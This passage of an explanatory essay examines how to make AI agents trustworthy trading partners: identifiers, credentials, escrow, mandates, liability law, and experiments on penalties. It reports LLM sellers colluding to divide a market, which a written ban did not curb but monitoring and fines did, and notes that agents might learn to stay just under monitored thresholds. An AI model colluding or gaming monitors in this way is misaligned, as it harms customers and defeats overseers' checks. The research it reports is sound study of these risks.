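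*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests using an existing technology, the *decentralized identifier*, to give each agent a unique name that the agent or its owner controls without a central authority. The name leads to a file of cryptographic keys that anyone can use to check that a message came from the name's holder. Some of these names are disposable, while others leave a record on the Bitcoin blockchain. A disposable name may be fine for a single errand, but a cheat can discard it and take a new one.

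One person could also run hundreds of agents that appear to be independent, which computer scientists call a *Sybil attack*. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that a different person controls each account. BrightID checks a person's connections to people it has already verified, and Worldcoin scans the person's iris. Neither method stops someone from selling a verified account. For a business, it would probably be better to tie the agent's name to a registered company with property that a court could seize.

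A record can be attached to a lasting name. Tomašev and colleagues propose *verifiable credentials*, which are signed statements that nobody can alter undetected. A marketplace might sign a statement that the second sewing shop has completed 40 orders. The shop can then show it to new buyers, whose agents check the signature. Those buyers have to trust the marketplace instead of the shop's own claim.

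Because the shop chooses which credentials to show, it can leave out the order it ruined. It can also earn good credentials by trading with itself through a second account. A buyer could get around the omission by asking the marketplace for the full record, but self-trading is harder to detect. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 model by the economist Harry Pei in which traders can manipulate their records. In the model, cooperation always breaks down if those traders stay in the market for a long time, but it can sometimes survive if they stay for a moderate time.

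Complete records can also be too harsh. An agent that broke one contract by accident might never find another partner, and Hadfield and Koh point to research in which erasing some records leaves traders better off. They also ask whether agents should be able to sell their records. That would give an agent with a good record another reason to protect it, but it would also let a dishonest agent buy one.

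Online marketplaces have kept ratings of human sellers for decades. The best example among agents so far is the payment records in the Diagon experiment.

### Holding the money and limiting the agent

Under *escrow*, a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. The second shop would know that the $12,000 for 500 dresses had been set aside, and the dress company would know that the shop couldn't collect it without sending the dresses. Somebody still has to decide whether the dresses are good enough. A buyer may reject good work to force a discount, and a shop may send dresses that pass a quick inspection but fall apart in the wash.

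Escrow can therefore replace the incentive of future business only to the extent that the inspector is reliable. In the earlier example, careless finishing saved the shop $4,000 a month. If the escrow service held back $5,000 and detected careless finishing 80 percent of the time, the shop would expect to lose as much as it saved. If the service detected it only half the time, the shop would expect to gain $1,500 by finishing carelessly.

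Many online marketplaces hold payments for human traders in this way. Diagon had a weaker version that protected only half the price.

A *signed mandate* is a document in which a principal, such as a company, sets out what its agent may agree to, for example buying up to 500 dresses at no more than $26 each. The mandate makes it harder for an impostor to order in the company's name, and harder for the company to deny later that it authorized the deal. But another agent could still talk the company's agent into a bad deal within the limits. The mandate can also weaken the company's bargaining position, because a shop that reads it learns that it can ask for $26. A service could keep the price limit secret and confirm only whether a proposed price was acceptable, but a shop that could try several prices would soon work out the limit.

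In September 2025, Google announced a payment protocol based on signed mandates. Colliander reported that Anthropic has explored a similar document for agents that negotiate.

### Who answers for the deal

If a dress company's agent orders 5,000 dresses instead of 500, somebody has to bear the loss. One option Hadfield and Koh describe is to require every agent that makes contracts to have a registered person or company that is liable for everything the agent does. But courts seldom hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent, and a principal is normally bound only by acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. An instruction as general as "go make $1 million" leaves that authority very unclear.

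The other way is to treat the agent as a legal person, as the law treats a corporation. The agent could then be sued in its own name, but it would need assets that a court could seize. Under either approach, people may try to avoid liability by trading through a company or an agent that owns almost nothing.

The main international text on such contracts is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024. According to the UN Information Service (2024), the law is meant to support automation in international contracts, including the use of AI and deals between machines. The UN General Assembly adopted its resolution *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) without a vote that December. UNCITRAL defines an automated system as one that can act without a person having to review its actions or intervene. The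 definition includes systems whose behavior isn't fully predictable, so it covers language models as well as simple ordering programs.

Unless the parties agree otherwise, the model law treats the system's actions as those of the person who uses it to carry them out. But the other side can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side knew this or should have known. A shop that had sewn 500 dresses a season for a buyer for ten years ought to question an order for 5,000, while a shop with no such history might reasonably accept it. Past dealings would therefore still matter even when software makes the entire contract.

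A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it, and it is unclear which countries, if any, have enacted this one. UNCITRAL's earlier texts on electronic commerce have become law in more than a hundred jurisdictions. The Commonwealth has produced its own model law to help members adopt the newer texts, including the one on automated contracting, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

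National rules differ, and Kern, in *From Code to Consent*, considers this an obstacle to using AI in cross-border supply chains. In the United States, nearly every state has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two programs can form a contract that no person has reviewed. Such laws determine whether the dress company has a contract, but not whether it must look for another use for puckered fabric.

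### Designing an economy for agents

Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think these instruments should be part of a larger design. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of markets in which agents trade with one another, and ask how easily trouble there could spread to the human economy. They expect such an economy to emerge unplanned, with few barriers between it and the human economy. As a warning, they cite the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices.

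One proposal is to set up barriers and rules for agent markets in advance, because people can't supervise thousands of decisions a second. Agents might use a separate currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. Other AI systems would monitor the agents' transactions, and regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that broke the rules. Governments might also ban trade with unregistered agents.

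Tomašev and colleagues also worry that people with better agents will get better deals. They suggest giving each user's agent the same budget to bid for shared resources, an idea they take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The aim is for no user to prefer another user's purchases and leftover money to their own. They acknowledge that a more capable agent may still bid more cleverly with the same budget.

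In one of their examples, two agents want the same holiday accommodation. One pays the other to give way, and the agent that gives way can spend the money on something its user cares about more. This seems an excellent arrangement for strangers. But between the dress company and its old shop, it would put a price on each favor and risk the crowding out described earlier.

Hadfield and Koh make fewer firm proposals. They think registration is essential and new liability rules are probably necessary, and that agents in some fields, such as law and finance, may need licenses like those for human professionals. Agents might also have to use approved platforms where others can monitor them. Hadfield and Koh argue that governments and outside researchers will need information that AI developers now keep secret, because testing a finished model isn't enough to show how it will behave.

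### Penalties for sellers that divide a market

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) would rely on formal penalties alone. In *Institutional AI*, they argue that people follow norms partly because of moral commitments, emotions and concern for their reputation, and that AI systems may have no reliable equivalent. They want rules outside the agents to make good conduct the most profitable choice, whatever the agents' own goals.

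The proposal uses the distinction between norms and rules drawn by the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom. A norm states who must do what, and when, while a rule also states the penalty. "A shop must call when the fabric puckers" is a norm, and adding "or lose its deposit" makes it a rule. In the proposed system, a public document lists the rules, the penalties and how violators can regain good standing. One program looks for violations in public data, and another applies the penalties and keeps a permanent log.

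Pierucci and colleagues argue that checking a market's rules is easier than checking its agents. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, and any pair might behave badly together, but designers would need to check the rules only once. This works only if the monitor detects violations and the penalty exceeds whatever an agent could gain from them. A new model might find a more profitable or harder-to-detect violation, and the designers would then have to check the rules again.

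In a companion paper also titled *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on two competing sellers. Each seller chose how much of two products to make, and each product's price fell as its total supply rose. The danger was that the sellers would divide the market, each taking a different product.

The researchers were replicating an earlier study in which sellers could earn more by dividing the market. The price of each product is 100 − Q/2, where Q is the total quantity of that product, and each seller can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. If the sellers compete, both prices settle at about 63 and each seller earns about 1,444 a round. If they divide the market, so that each makes only its cheaper product, both prices rise to 70 and each seller earns 1,800 a round, about 356 more.

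To deter this, the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size must be at least 356. The penalties began with a warning, followed by fines of 35, 75 and then 100 percent of a round's profit, and finally suspension from the market. With a profit of 1,800, the lowest fine is 630, which deters only if the chance of receiving it is at least 56 percent. For the highest fine, a 20 percent chance is enough. Sellers could earn credits toward a lower fine by spreading their production more evenly for two rounds.

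The sellers ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone or in mixed pairs. The table shows the results of 90 runs under each set of conditions.

| Outcome | No rules | Written ban in the prompt | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

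The written ban did not reliably change how much the sellers colluded, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. Penalties reduced collusion in all six combinations of models, mostly by correcting sellers during the runs. The system imposed 427 fines but only 12 suspensions, and it issued at least one warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs.

The benefit to customers is less clear. The researchers measured collusion by how unevenly the sellers divided production, but the monitor also penalized that unevenness and sent the sellers notices with instructions to correct it. The results don't include what customers paid, and the fines account for part of the fall in profit. A rule against uneven production could also do harm in other markets. If one sewing shop is better at silk and another at denim, customers may be better off when each specializes.

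The experiment also had no version with notices but no fines, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the fines. In Garra's pricing experiment, a warning and a hidden penalty each lowered prices, which suggests that both can matter. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that sellers might learn to stay just inside fixed thresholds, and that a two-seller market leaves out much, including contracts and the arrival of new competitors.

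### Why moderate enforcement can do harm

Bohnet and colleagues showed how weak penalties could be worse than none, even if strong ones work. In their model, a buyer decides whether to enter a contract, and a seller then decides whether to keep it. If the seller breaks it, a court compensates the buyer with some probability and makes the seller pay the costs.

In their experiment, the buyer and seller each got 50 cents if the buyer stayed out and 150 cents if the seller kept the contract. If the seller broke it and the court did not intervene, the seller got 250 cents and the buyer got 20. If the court intervened, the seller got 120 cents and the buyer got 150. The table shows each side's expected payoff when the seller breaks the contract.

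| Chance that the court enforces the contract | Buyer's average from a cheat | Seller's average from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33 cents | 237 cents |
| 50% | 85 cents | 185 cents |
| 90% | 137 cents | 133 cents |

At 90 percent, cheating pays less than the 150 cents from honest work, so even a selfish seller keeps the contract. At 10 percent, a buyer earns less from dealing with a cheat than from staying out, so the buyer has to look for an honest seller. Honest sellers get the contracts and earn 150 cents, while known cheats get only 50. At 50 percent, a buyer earns more from dealing with a cheat than from staying out, and so has no reason to be careful. Cheats then get as many contracts as honest sellers and earn more from each.

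Bohnet and colleagues assume that whichever character earns more becomes more common. With these payoffs, honesty spreads when the chance of enforcement is below 23 percent and declines when it is between 23 and 77 percent. Above 77 percent, everyone keeps their contracts and character makes no difference.

They tested this with 154 people, most of whom met a new partner in each of nine rounds. Different groups spent the first three rounds under weak, moderate or strong enforcement, and then all had six rounds with enforcement at 10 percent. In the groups that changed partners, the share of contracts that sellers kept rose from 41 percent in the fourth round to 77 percent in the ninth. Of 69 sellers, 33 switched from cheating to honesty and four went the other way. Sellers were more likely to keep a contract the longer their group had been under weak enforcement, and less likely if the group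 had begun under moderate enforcement.

This supports the prediction, but the explanation doesn't quite fit the experiment. In the model, weak enforcement favors honesty because buyers can recognize honest sellers. In the experiment, however, people were anonymous and learned only how the whole group had behaved. Bohnet and colleagues themselves show mathematically that when buyers can't tell sellers apart, weak enforcement favors dishonest sellers. So something else probably made the sellers more honest. They may have wanted to keep buyers in the market, although that doesn't explain why they were still honest in the last round.

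Weak enforcement also left a lot of trade undone. About half the buyers stayed out even in the last round, and both sides fulfilled only 26 of the 69 possible contracts. Strong enforcement produced the most successful trade in the short run.

### Rules that help buyers find honest sellers

*The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement* (Bartling, Fehr and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer experiment, which found that enforcement and trust can strengthen each other. In each market, seven buyers and ten sellers traded for 15 periods. Buyers offered a price and asked for a quality, but sellers could deliver any quality. Before trading, some buyers saw an earlier market where sellers had rewarded high prices with high quality, and others saw one where sellers hadn't.

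If buyers could go back on the price and nobody had a lasting identity, trusting buyers did no better than distrustful ones. Making the price binding helped trusting buyers until they learned that generous offers didn't pay on average. With binding prices and lasting identities, trusting buyers made generous offers, found out which sellers deserved them and kept going back to those sellers. Distrustful buyers under the same rules offered low prices from the start, so they never found the good sellers. In a further version, where buyers could see the record of every seller with a contract, enforcement was strong enough to make up for low trust.

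The two experiments seem to conflict because they studied different kinds of partial enforcement. Bartling and colleagues gave buyers tools for finding reliable sellers, which made trust more useful. In Bohnet and colleagues' experiment, a court sometimes compensated careless buyers, which gave buyers less reason to find out whom they were dealing with. A market would be more like the first experiment if it identified agents and shared their records, and more like the second if it refunded half of all victims.

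Part of Bohnet and colleagues' model may apply even better to agents than to people. Higher earnings for cheats don't usually change a person's character, but a firm can replace its agent with a more profitable one overnight.

The case for weak enforcement applies much less well to AI agents, because it depends on careful buyers who can recognize honesty. Erlei and Meub's AI buyers kept returning to sellers who cheated them but charged low prices, and a buyer normally can't see the instructions that make a seller honest or dishonest. If agents have this much trouble recognizing honesty, leaving them to judge one another would probably reward cheating.

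Regulators who can't detect most cheating could increase the penalty for it. In Bohnet and colleagues' experiment, a seller who lost in court ended up only 30 cents worse off than an honest one. If the difference were more than about $3.33, any chance of enforcement high enough to make buyers careless would also deter cheats. But an honest shop would face the same penalty if the monitor mistook it for a cheat.
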